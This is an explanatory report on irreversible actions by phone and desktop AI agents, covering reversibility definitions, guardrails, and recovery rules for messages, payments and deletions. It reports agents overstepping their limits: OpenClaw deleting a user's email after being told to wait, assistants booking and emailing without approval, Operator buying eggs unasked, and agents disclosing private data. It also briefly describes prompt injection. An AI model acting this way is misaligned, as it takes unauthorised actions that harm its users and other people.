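# Irreversible Actions by Phone and Desktop AI Agents

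## How phone and desktop agents act for their users

A device agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's phone, browser or desktop, either by using the on-screen interface or by calling functions that apps provide. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as ordering groceries or clearing out an inbox, and the agent works out the steps. Because it acts through the user's accounts, it can send messages, spend money, delete data and change settings. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo.

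In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, deleted a large amount of email belonging to its user, Summer Yue, after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had tried the workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed the agent at her real inbox and asked which messages it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It started deleting anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a screenshot in which she tells the agent this afterwards. TechBriefly reports that the agent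 deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, though that may loosely paraphrase Yue's joke about watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox".

The reported cause is compaction. A language model can take account of only a limited amount of text at a time, its context window, so when a long session fills the window, the agent software compresses the earlier text and carries on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* relays Yue's suggestion that her main inbox was too large for the agent and set off compaction, and Goldman reports that the agent lost her original instruction in the real inbox. This is Yue's own diagnosis, and she was not certain of all of it. Before the incident she had removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files, and she thought she might have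 missed one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the case that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's request to wait was stored as text in the same memory as the emails, and the agent could run the delete command without passing a separate check. The weeks of success on the test inbox were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If the size of the real inbox caused the failure, a small inbox could not have revealed it.

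### The observe-and-act loop

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, reviewed 87 systems and describe them with a common set of terms. At each step *t* the device is in some state, which covers every running program. The agent receives only a partial view of that state, the observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which might be a screenshot of the app in front. From the observation and the user's instruction *i* it selects an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. In the simplest case:

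*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π( · | *o<sub>t</sub>*, *i* )

The policy, π, is usually a trained model. It assigns a probability to each possible action given what is on the screen and what the user asked for, and the agent samples its next action from that distribution. The device executes the action, and the agent observes the new state. This repeats until the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a step limit. In practice, agents also need a memory of earlier observations, because the current screen rarely shows everything they have done.

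OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) is an early commercial example. The software added a screenshot to the model's context, and the model reasoned in text about the next step, then clicked, scrolled or typed with a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI has since retired Operator, the product built on that model, but Sager and colleagues describe the same cycle as the general one.

When a user asks an agent to order a takeaway meal, the agent reads the home screen of a food app and produces an abstract action, such as "tap the search field". A process called grounding converts this into a tap at particular screen coordinates, which the phone can execute. The agent then types the name of a dish, picks one of the results and adds it to the basket. Some steps later, it reaches a screen with a button for placing the order. Tapping that button is the commit action, the single step at which the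 operation takes effect. Until then, the user can empty the basket and no order will have been placed. The tap that places the order has the same form as the tap on the search field, since both are specified by a pair of coordinates.

The loop has weaknesses that matter most at the commit action. Sager and colleagues found that most research systems take a screenshot only after each action and assume that the screen doesn't change in between. On a real phone, an email can arrive or a price can change between the screenshot and the tap. Errors also add up. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps becomes "chaotic" over 20 of them. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. That estimate is too low for the steps leading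 up to an order, because agents recover from many mistakes, often by pressing the back button. The assumption of no recovery fits the commit action better, because pressing back does not recall a sent email.

### Tapping the screen and calling an app

An agent can act without using the screen. Many apps and services offer functions that other software can call directly. An agent with access to them can issue a command such as "send email", with the recipient and text filled in, instead of finding the Send button. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to do this. As Yan explains, the agent's host application requests a list of a server's functions, which MCP calls tools, and receives a name, description and input format for each. It can then call any of them. New tools can become available during a task.

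Screen control works in more apps because it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. An agent can use it wherever a person could do the job by hand, which was OpenAI's argument for it in 2025. Sager and colleagues also favour agents that look at the screen as an image over agents that read the code behind a page. On Mind2Web, a test built from realistic websites, agents reading page text succeeded in fewer than 10% of tasks, while agents using images succeeded in up to 38%. Those results come from papers published up to 2024 and are a poor guide to how capable agents are today, but the reason for the difference still applies. Developers label the code behind their pages inconsistently, while buttons and forms look much the same everywhere.

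App calls are easier to supervise. Each call has a name, and software between the agent and the service can read the call and hold it before it takes effect. Yan built a proxy that does this. But the name is only a clue to what the call will do, because no central authority checks that a tool matches its developer's description. A tool with a harmless label may have serious effects.

The two routes also differ in how much power the agent receives. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser and treats later requests that carry the cookie as that person's own. An agent working in the same browser session can therefore do everything the signed-in user can do there, whether or not the task requires it. For example, an agent asked to find one receipt in a mailbox is also able to delete the mailbox. The help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*,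 another product that the company has withdrawn, warned that an agent signed in to a site could reach emails, files and account settings, share those files and change those settings. It added that cookies persisted from one session to the next, so the access could outlast the task.

An app connection can give an agent narrower access. Meta (2026) lets users of its Muse agent choose whether it may only read their mail or also send mail on their behalf. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can restrict a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta also hides passwords from the agent. This protects the password, but once the agent has signed in, it still has full access to the account unless something else limits it.

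The access an agent inherits from its user is riskier because the agent also reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or message, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant when it reads a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another site. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password because the agent is already signed in.

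### The agents in use in late 2026

OpenAI launched its consumer agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month and opened them to the $20 tier on 2 December, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They use both kinds of control. They have a cloud computer with a web browser and connections to more than 4,000 apps, according to a news item carried by MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026). They can also sign in to websites with logins from a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*.

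A Dot can work while its user is away. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill and look for a better deal when the price rises. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses. In a sample task from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought weeks ago has dropped in price. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user never asked for that task, so the original request gives little guidance on how far the agent may go.

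Meta's Muse also launched in September 2026, starting in the United States, and is free for most uses. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's data centres. Meta says Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms in a browser and negotiate on the user's behalf, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Both Muse and Dots ask the user to approve purchases.

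On phones, Google's Gemini works other companies' apps by tapping through them. It opens an app on a virtual screen, goes through the steps and stops just before checkout, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*. Google began in March 2026 with six apps for rides, food delivery and coffee on Samsung's Galaxy S26, and later added its own Pixel 10. By November the list of permitted apps had reached 134, of which 20 were test entries. Gemini can use only apps on the list, so in India it can order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy. Microsoft Word and Outlook are listed, but Gemini cannot yet operate them directly. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the feature reached Britain, India and Japan in November as a beta for adults, and that users there also confirm the final order.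 Google also offers a broader Gemini agent that can shop, phone businesses and manage a user's day. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported in November that Google had stopped charging for it.

Unlike these products, OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, and users decide what to connect to it. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman about an agent that arranged a dry-cleaning pickup for him. It wrote to the cleaner, settled the time by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection and reported back. Greenstein still thought OpenClaw should not feel safe to most people.

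### Four kinds of action

Most of what these agents do along the way, such as searching, scrolling and comparing prices, changes nothing that anyone will need to undo. The actions with lasting effects fall mainly into four kinds:

- **Messages:** emails, chat messages, posts and form submissions that reach other people.
- **Payments:** purchases, bookings and transfers.
- **Deletions:** the removal of emails, files, photos or other data.
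- **Account changes:** new passwords, altered settings, sharing permissions, and subscriptions started or cancelled.

In 2025, OpenAI listed possible agent mistakes ranging from a typo in an email to buying the wrong item and permanently deleting an important document. Yan similarly sorts agent actions into spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Reading private data doesn't change the account, so the lasting harm usually comes when the agent then passes the data on in a message.

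One errand can involve several kinds of action. Booking a hotel room involves a payment, usually a message to the hotel, and perhaps a new account with the booking site. These actions differ in how much the user can recover, which depends as much on the service and other people as on the agent.

### Benchmarks, guardrails and two kinds of error

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. WebArena, for example, uses offline copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services, so an agent can buy or delete things without harming anyone. WebVoyager uses live websites, and OSWorld tests control of a whole operating system. OpenAI's 2025 model completed 87% of the tasks on WebVoyager but only 38.1% on OSWorld, where people completed 72.4%. These scores are long out of date, but the gap between them shows how much a result depends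 on the choice of tasks. A newer benchmark, OpenAI's LifeVal, covers errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, as Forlini reported.

A success rate also misses any harmful actions that the benchmark doesn't check for. For example, if the scoring rule checks only that the agent booked the right class, an agent that books the class but also deletes a calendar entry gets full marks.

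A guardrail is a separate rule or model that checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Muse has a guardrail called Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine as the agent but is isolated from it. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw existed only in the agent's context, so it was not a guardrail. A check outside that context would still have been in force after compaction.

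Guardrails make two kinds of mistakes. A missed case is a dangerous action that the guardrail lets through as harmless. A false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks or sends to the user. Yan points out that the consequences are unequal, because a missed case may get past the rule that should have stopped it, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary question or a blocked step.

False alarms can still outnumber real ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. A guardrail that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will raise 67 alarms, and 49 of them, nearly three in four, will be false. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. False alarms can then contribute to a user approving a dangerous action later. A single accuracy figure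 does not show these errors, since a guardrail that let all 1,000 actions through would be right 98% of the time while missing all 20 dangerous ones.

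## What it means for an action to be irreversible

### The definition in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers in this field call an action reversible if some sequence of the available actions brings back the earlier state. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, give a current formal version. A state *s* is a set of facts, such as "the package is at the depot". An action *a* has preconditions, which must be among those facts before the action can happen. It deletes some facts and adds others:

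*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The action is reversible over a set of states if, for every state *s* in the set where the action is possible, there is a sequence of actions π such that:

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

Loading a package onto a truck meets this definition, because unloading the package from the same truck at the same place undoes it. The same remedy works whatever else is true at the time, which makes the action uniformly reversible. For other actions, the remedy depends on the state beforehand. Suppose an agent turns on a phone's dark mode without checking the current setting. The remedy is to turn dark mode off if it was off before, and to do nothing if it was already on. The phone looks the same afterwards either way, so the agent cannot tell which remedy applies.

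The definition requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, even if nobody knows what it is. Taken literally, it makes deleting a text document reversible for any agent that can type, because some series of keystrokes would recreate the text, though only someone who still has the text could find that series.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which facts the state includes. If a model of a messaging app includes only the messages in each conversation, sending is reversible because deleting removes the message, even if the recipient has read it and acted on it. Adding the recipient's knowledge to the state would make sending irreversible, because nothing in the app makes people forget. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that payments, messages and other outside effects often have no literal undo because the agent does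 not own them. The formula also applies the remedy to *a*[*s*], the state immediately after the action, but on a shared service, other people may have changed something by the time anyone notices the mistake.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

A definition written for AI agents deals with these gaps. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

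- **A record:** a full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action.
- **The power to restore:** the actor can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
- **No outside contact:** no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet some requirements for reversibility and fail others. An audit log may record every change without providing a way to undo it. A company may keep the data of a deleted account, but if only its support staff can reopen the account, the user can't restore it alone. Someone who publishes a post by mistake may have a saved copy of the old page and a working delete button, but neither helps once strangers have read the post.

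The second requirement depends on who has to restore the earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) takes the narrowest view, in which an effect is irreversible if the agent's runtime, the software that executes its actions, cannot restore that state alone. By this definition, deleting a file from a cloud store outside the runtime's control is irreversible even if the user can recover it from the trash. This is sensible for software that has to recover by itself, but too strict for describing what a person stands to lose, because the person may also be able to undo the effect. For consumer agents, a reversible action is better defined as one whose effects the user, or the agent acting for the user, can fully undo.

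### Restoration and compensation

Many actions fail these requirements without leaving the user much worse off. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases, proposing that a long operation be split into a series of smaller transactions. If the series stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that has already taken effect.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines irreversible actions for agents whose users change their minds during a task. It distinguishes restoration, which returns the world to its earlier state, from compensation, which leaves the world in a different state that is acceptable under the user's revised request. Examples of compensation are sending a correction after an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive,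 as when an agent deletes unique data that has no backup. It follows from these definitions that better planning cannot remove the consequences of an irreversible action once the agent has taken it. The agent can avoid them only by not taking the action or by taking it later.

The word "acceptable" leaves room for disagreement, and researchers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, while *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* lists it as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi also treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Much of the disagreement disappears once the content is known. A correction can offset an email that gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not one that sent the user's medical results to a stranger. A label for the command "send email" has to cover both cases, so a cautious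 designer will label it irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi's specification sorts actions into five classes, each with a default policy for the agent:

| Class | Criterion | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes no external state within the declared boundary | Act autonomously |
| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
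| R2, compensable | The actor knows a further step that leads to an equivalent state it accepts, and can tell in advance that the cost is limited | Ask first, unless the user has already approved a budget that covers the cost |
| R3, hard to recover | Getting the earlier state back takes a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
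| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something unrecoverably or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

If an action has several effects, the highest class applies. R1, R2 and R4 correspond to reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 matches these categories less neatly because it combines the difficulty of recovery with the type of thing that changed. A new sharing permission belongs in R3 because it affects access, even if one tap would remove it. Waghmare and Sufi list combining the two criteria as a limitation of their scheme.

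They also published a draft registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It places 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools with some effect, 57% are in the irreversible class (R4) and 15% in the restorable one (R1). These figures count tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

Compensation can also be a matter of degree. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a guardrail that gives each undo step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence that a human author has in the entry. A compensating step scores:

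*w* × (1 − *w*<sub>loss</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>loss</sub> is the weight given to what the user does not get back, such as a cancellation fee. With full confidence and a loss weight of 0.1, a step scores 0.9. Irreversible steps and outside side effects score zero, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The author sets a loss weight for each type of loss in advance, so a small fee and a ruinous one get the same score unless the author lists them separately.

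### Time limits, stages and leftover effects

The classes describe an action at one moment, but the options for undoing it change afterwards. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues at Apple and the University of Washington studied this in *From Interaction to Impact* (2025). They drafted a taxonomy of the effects of an agent's actions in a phone app, then revised it in workshops with 12 experts. The draft had three levels of reversibility, based on whether an action could be undone instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. The participants agreed that reversibility was far more complex.

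The final taxonomy adds time limits and stages. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only within a set period, such as two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards, so an order can start out reversible and later become compensable. An action's undo window is the time in which the user can still cancel it or restore the earlier state.

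Reversals also differ in what they leave behind. Undoing a formatting change returns a document to its initial state, but reverting an edit in a shared document may leave the edit visible in the history. A reversal can also have new effects, such as the confirmation emails sent after an order is cancelled.

An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. One workshop participant accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She did not notice immediately, and the change had a lasting effect on her learning. Changing the setting back would not have recovered the time she spent at the wrong level. The same problem arises when an agent works while its user is away, since the user may not see the result until the window has closed.

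The taxonomy is less precise about the worst cases. Its most severe level of reversibility is "irreversible without external actions", but the example is a deleted account that customer service has to restore, so the account is still recoverable. Zhang and colleagues cover permanent disclosure separately, under an action's impact on other users, where they note that people cannot "unsee" sensitive information.

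### Reversibility, severity and authorisation

Reversibility is different from severity, which is how much harm an action does. A text saying "thanks" to the wrong friend is irreversible once the friend has read it, but it does little harm. If an agent moves an online shop's product files to the bin on the shop's busiest day, the owner can restore every file, but the shop loses sales in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about compensable actions, which can cause serious harm before any compensation arrives. The lost sales are themselves an irreversible effect, but if every lost minute counted, nearly every mistake would be irreversible and the classes would be of little use.

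Authorisation is also separate from reversibility. A user who tells an agent to pay a certain person a certain amount has authorised the payment, even if no one can recall it. Waghmare and Sufi allow a user to explicitly authorise an R4 action that the agent must not take on its own initiative. An agent asked only to find a receipt has no authority to archive the rest of the inbox, although the user could move every message back. Archiving those messages would be overreach, an action that the user's request did not authorise. Summer Yue's agent likewise overreached when it deleted email after she had told it to wait, whether or not she could recover the messages.

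Kang and colleagues state that their score measures recoverability, not safety or whether the user authorised the action. A guardrail that checks only for irreversible actions would therefore allow the archiving agent to proceed but block the payment the user had ordered.

### Four test cases

Suppose an agent sends a message to the wrong person and deletes it after that person has read it. The conversation looks as it did before, so the action is reversible under the planning definition if the state covers only the conversation. However, it fails the requirement of no outside contact, and Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts it in R4. If the message was harmless and an apology settles the matter, "compensable" is a fairer description. If the message contained a secret, the action is irreversible, and deleting the message only stops other people from reading it there.

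**A refund minus a fee.** An agent books a $200 ticket for the wrong day, and the seller cancels it for a $30 fee. The user is $30 poorer, so the cancellation is compensation. The booking fits R2 if the fee was known beforehand and the user accepts it. The user may lose more than the fee if the right ticket has gone up in price since the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an available refund does not show that all the consequences are bounded. If the refund depends on a decision by the seller's staff, the booking belongs in R3.

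If an agent changes one paragraph of a shared document and a colleague then edits another, restoring the copy the agent saved at the start undoes the agent's change but also erases the colleague's work. The document matches its earlier state exactly, so the restoration fully meets the planning definition. The three requirements exclude this outcome only if the colleague counts as an outside party. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat preserving later work as a separate condition. In their tests, restoring the whole file erased later edits every time. The user wants the document as it would be if only the colleague had edited it, and no earlier version matches that because the document has never been in that state.

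**Text typed but not submitted.** *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) classes clearing a draft text field and toggling a checkbox on an unsubmitted form as reversible actions. There has been no commit action, and clearing the field restores its earlier state if it was empty before and the page has not passed the text on. If an agent closes a tab that holds the user's own unsaved draft, the action can be reversible or destructive, depending on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held drafts and then used the browser's command to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting.

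### How far people agree

Zhang and colleagues had 16 trained annotators apply their taxonomy to recordings of phone tasks. Two people labelled each recording, and a third settled disagreements. The first two chose the same label in 55.5% of cases for reversibility, 90.5% for the effects left by a reversal, and 95.0% for the action's overall impact.

The impact question was easier. It asked annotators whether the agent could safely act alone, whether they would want to confirm the action or see a summary first, or whether they would want to do it themselves. People can answer that from their own preferences, but to judge reversibility they need to know what the app allows after the last screen in the recording. The reversibility labels also overlap. Cancelling an order may take several steps, have a deadline and become harder after shipping, but each annotator could choose only one label.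 Some of the disagreement may therefore be between people who agree that the order can be cancelled but chose different labels.

These agreement figures are raw percentages with no correction for chance, which inflates the impact figure in particular. Most of the recordings came from two older datasets of mainly harmless tasks, where the annotators rated only 7.8% and 1.9% of recordings as having more than minimal impact. Across all the labelled recordings, about 85% had minimal impact. If the agreement figure covers all of them, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree nearly three-quarters of the time, which is still well below the reported 95.0%.

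The registry review produced a similarly low figure for reversibility, but it is weaker evidence. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 of the 536 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. For 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. AI also helped draft the registry.

This review can't give an accuracy figure because it had no correct answers to compare against. It compared two sets of judgments from the same project. Either set may be wrong where they differ, and they may share mistakes even where they match, especially as AI helped to produce both and the reviewer saw its suggestions before deciding. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong. It rated a browser tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option that lets the tool write a file.

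The match rate of 50.7% also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool even though these are rare in the registry. The ratings matched for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but for only one of 31 R1 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%, but it would still not be a measure of accuracy.

In the review, Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools, which were supposedly restorable, to a higher class. According to the paper, the differences arose partly from assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders may have observed the change. For example, the specification ignores incidental notifications, so a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi propose a further study in which several people independently rate the tools after the boundary of each action's effects has been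 fixed.

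## Messages, payments, deletions and account changes compared

Mail providers, shops, banks and storage services decide how much a user can recover after an agent's mistake. They designed most of their rules for a person who made the mistake and is still looking at the screen, but an agent's user may not find out until hours later.

### Messages

The commit action for a message is usually tapping Send, but some mail services wait a few seconds before sending it. Gmail waits five seconds by default, according to Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, and Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains how to extend this to 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Outlook.com can wait up to 30 seconds, according to Microsoft. Tapping Undo in that time stops the email before anyone else sees it, so the reversal is complete. After that, Gmail cannot recall the email, as the University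 of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns.

The Undo button appears in the browser or app that sent the email, and an agent that sends mail through an app call may never open either.

Chat services deliver messages immediately but let the sender remove them for a limited time. The time limits below come from Apple's *Unsend or edit a message on Mac*, the British consumer group Which? (for WhatsApp) and Signal's *Delete for everyone*.

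| Service | Time limit for removal | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A note in both people's conversations; the full message on devices with older software |
| Signal | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
| WhatsApp | Up to two days | A note that the sender deleted a message |
| SMS, MMS and RCS texts sent from Apple's Messages app | No removal | The full message |

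Editing a sent message is a poor substitute for deleting it, and deletion also has limits. iMessage users can edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes, but both people can open the earlier versions, so if an agent sends a secret by mistake and then edits it out, the recipient can still read it. Signal describes its own deletion as a "best effort", and Bitdefender, a security company, notes that WhatsApp's deletion feature cannot erase screenshots, downloaded media, notification previews or existing backups.

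Workplace email can be easier to take back. According to Microsoft, Outlook users can recall a message if the recipient has a Microsoft 365 or Exchange account in the same organisation. The recall takes place in the recipient's cloud mailbox. It also works on messages that the recipient has already read, unless administrators turn this off, but the recipient will still know what the message said.

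Several agents have disclosed private information. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer a seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes an agent that posted chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack.

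Most misdirected messages do less damage. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026) reports that the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said her assistant, Instinct, sent an email without consulting her, though she called its contents innocuous. A follow-up email can deal with a case like that, but it works less well if the agent has accepted an offer or made a promise, because the recipient may already have relied on that commitment.

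### Payments: refunds, chargebacks and instant transfers

The commit action for a payment is the tap that places the order or confirms the transfer. The user's options afterwards depend mostly on the payment method.

When a user pays by card, the bank that issued the card usually reserves the money first, and the shop collects it later, often when it ships the goods. If the shop cancels the order before collecting, the bank releases the reservation and the user pays nothing. Once the shop has collected the money, the user can get it back through a refund or a chargeback. The shop grants a refund under its own returns policy or because the law requires one. In a chargeback, the user's bank reclaims the money from the shop's bank under the card network's rules, but the shop can contest this, so the user may not get the money back.

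The EU's Consumer Rights Directive also lets consumers who buy goods online withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them. The buyer usually pays to send the goods back. Buyers don't have to give a reason, so the right covers an agent's bad choice as well as a person's. It does not cover perishable or custom-made goods, or bookings for a fixed date such as hotel rooms and car hire. US federal law has no equivalent for online purchases, so an American user usually depends on the shop's policy.

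Companies advertise agents for errands such as fixed-date bookings, which can be expensive to cancel. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved, according to Vogel. The booking was compensable because it could be cancelled for a fee.

Instant transfers offer much less protection. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation requires the money to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds, at any hour. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the main EU law on payments, the payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once the bank has received it. In the United States, users of the transfer service Zelle cannot cancel a payment to someone already enrolled in it. The payer can ask for the money back, but recovering an authorised payment usually depends on the recipient's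 cooperation. The EU regulation also requires banks to check that the recipient's name matches the account before the payer approves a transfer. This check can catch a wrong account number, but not an agent's choice of the wrong person.

Cards are safer than transfers for an agent that may buy the wrong thing, because card networks have a dispute procedure, with a bank on each side and time to use it. A transfer to a stranger has no comparable procedure for a payment that the user authorised and now regrets.

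### Who pays for a purchase the user did not approve

In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and Fowler did not consider at the time that these also gave it access to his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, a carton arrived at his door although he had never given permission to buy it.

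Fowler had given the agent access to his card but had not approved the purchase. Laws on unauthorised payments mostly concern thieves, who were given neither. An agent is more like a relative or employee who misuses a card they were lent, a case these laws also cover.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer, without actual authority, from which the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the transfer does not count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. The official commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave, and makes the consumer fully liable.

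If a court treated an agent like that co-worker, the user would bear the loss. But Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might decide that the user gave access to the company providing the agent, which does count as a person. Or it might treat the agent as the user's tool, so that the user initiated the transfer and the rule on unauthorised transfers does not apply. Under either reading, the bank would not have to refund the user. The user's best argument is probably that logging an agent in to a shop to search it is not the same as giving it the means to pay. Neither the regulation nor its commentary addresses that situation.

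A prompt injection attack gives the user a stronger case. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that a consumer tricked into revealing account details has not "furnished" them to the thief. A user might apply that reasoning when a malicious web page tricks their agent, although the page deceived the agent rather than the user, who had willingly given the agent access.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised if the person making the purchase lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. When an agent places an order from the user's own account with the user's saved card, the shop has little reason to doubt that the order is authorised. It is also hard for cardholders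 to argue that they received no benefit if they have used the goods.

Under the EU's PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to that payment in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies authorising it, a record that someone used the card or login does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. These rules seem more favourable to the payer than the American ones in a case like Fowler's.

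One remaining obstacle is that the agreed form of consent may be no more than entering the card details or pressing a button, and an agent can do both. Another is that the payer must keep security credentials safe and can bear the whole loss if they breach this duty through gross negligence. It is not settled whether signing an agent in to an account amounts to gross negligence. US law protects consumers more on this point, because under Regulation E a bank cannot use a consumer's carelessness to increase the consumer's liability.

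In Europe, strong customer authentication may settle many cases before those questions arise. PSD2 requires two independent proofs of identity for most online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. An agent using a saved card would usually have to wait until its user approved the payment on a phone. Some payments are exempt, including many small ones. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently.

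According to Which?, it is not yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback would cover purchases made within an AI platform in Britain. Under Section 75, a credit card provider shares responsibility with the seller if something goes wrong with a purchase between £100 and £30,000.

A user may also have a claim against the agent's provider. Vogel notes that California law now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, but the user must still show that the company is liable. For a small purchase, complaining to the shop is easier. A speaker on an industry panel covered by Fortune (2026) said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably still expect Gap to refund him. He called this "perceptual liability". A shop that wants to keep a loyal customer may give the refund even if the law doesn't require it.

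According to Vogel, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and Schwab's chief executive said the brokerage was blocking unauthorised ones. Blocking these agents prevents some mistakes, but it doesn't determine who pays for a purchase an agent makes at an ordinary shop.

### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

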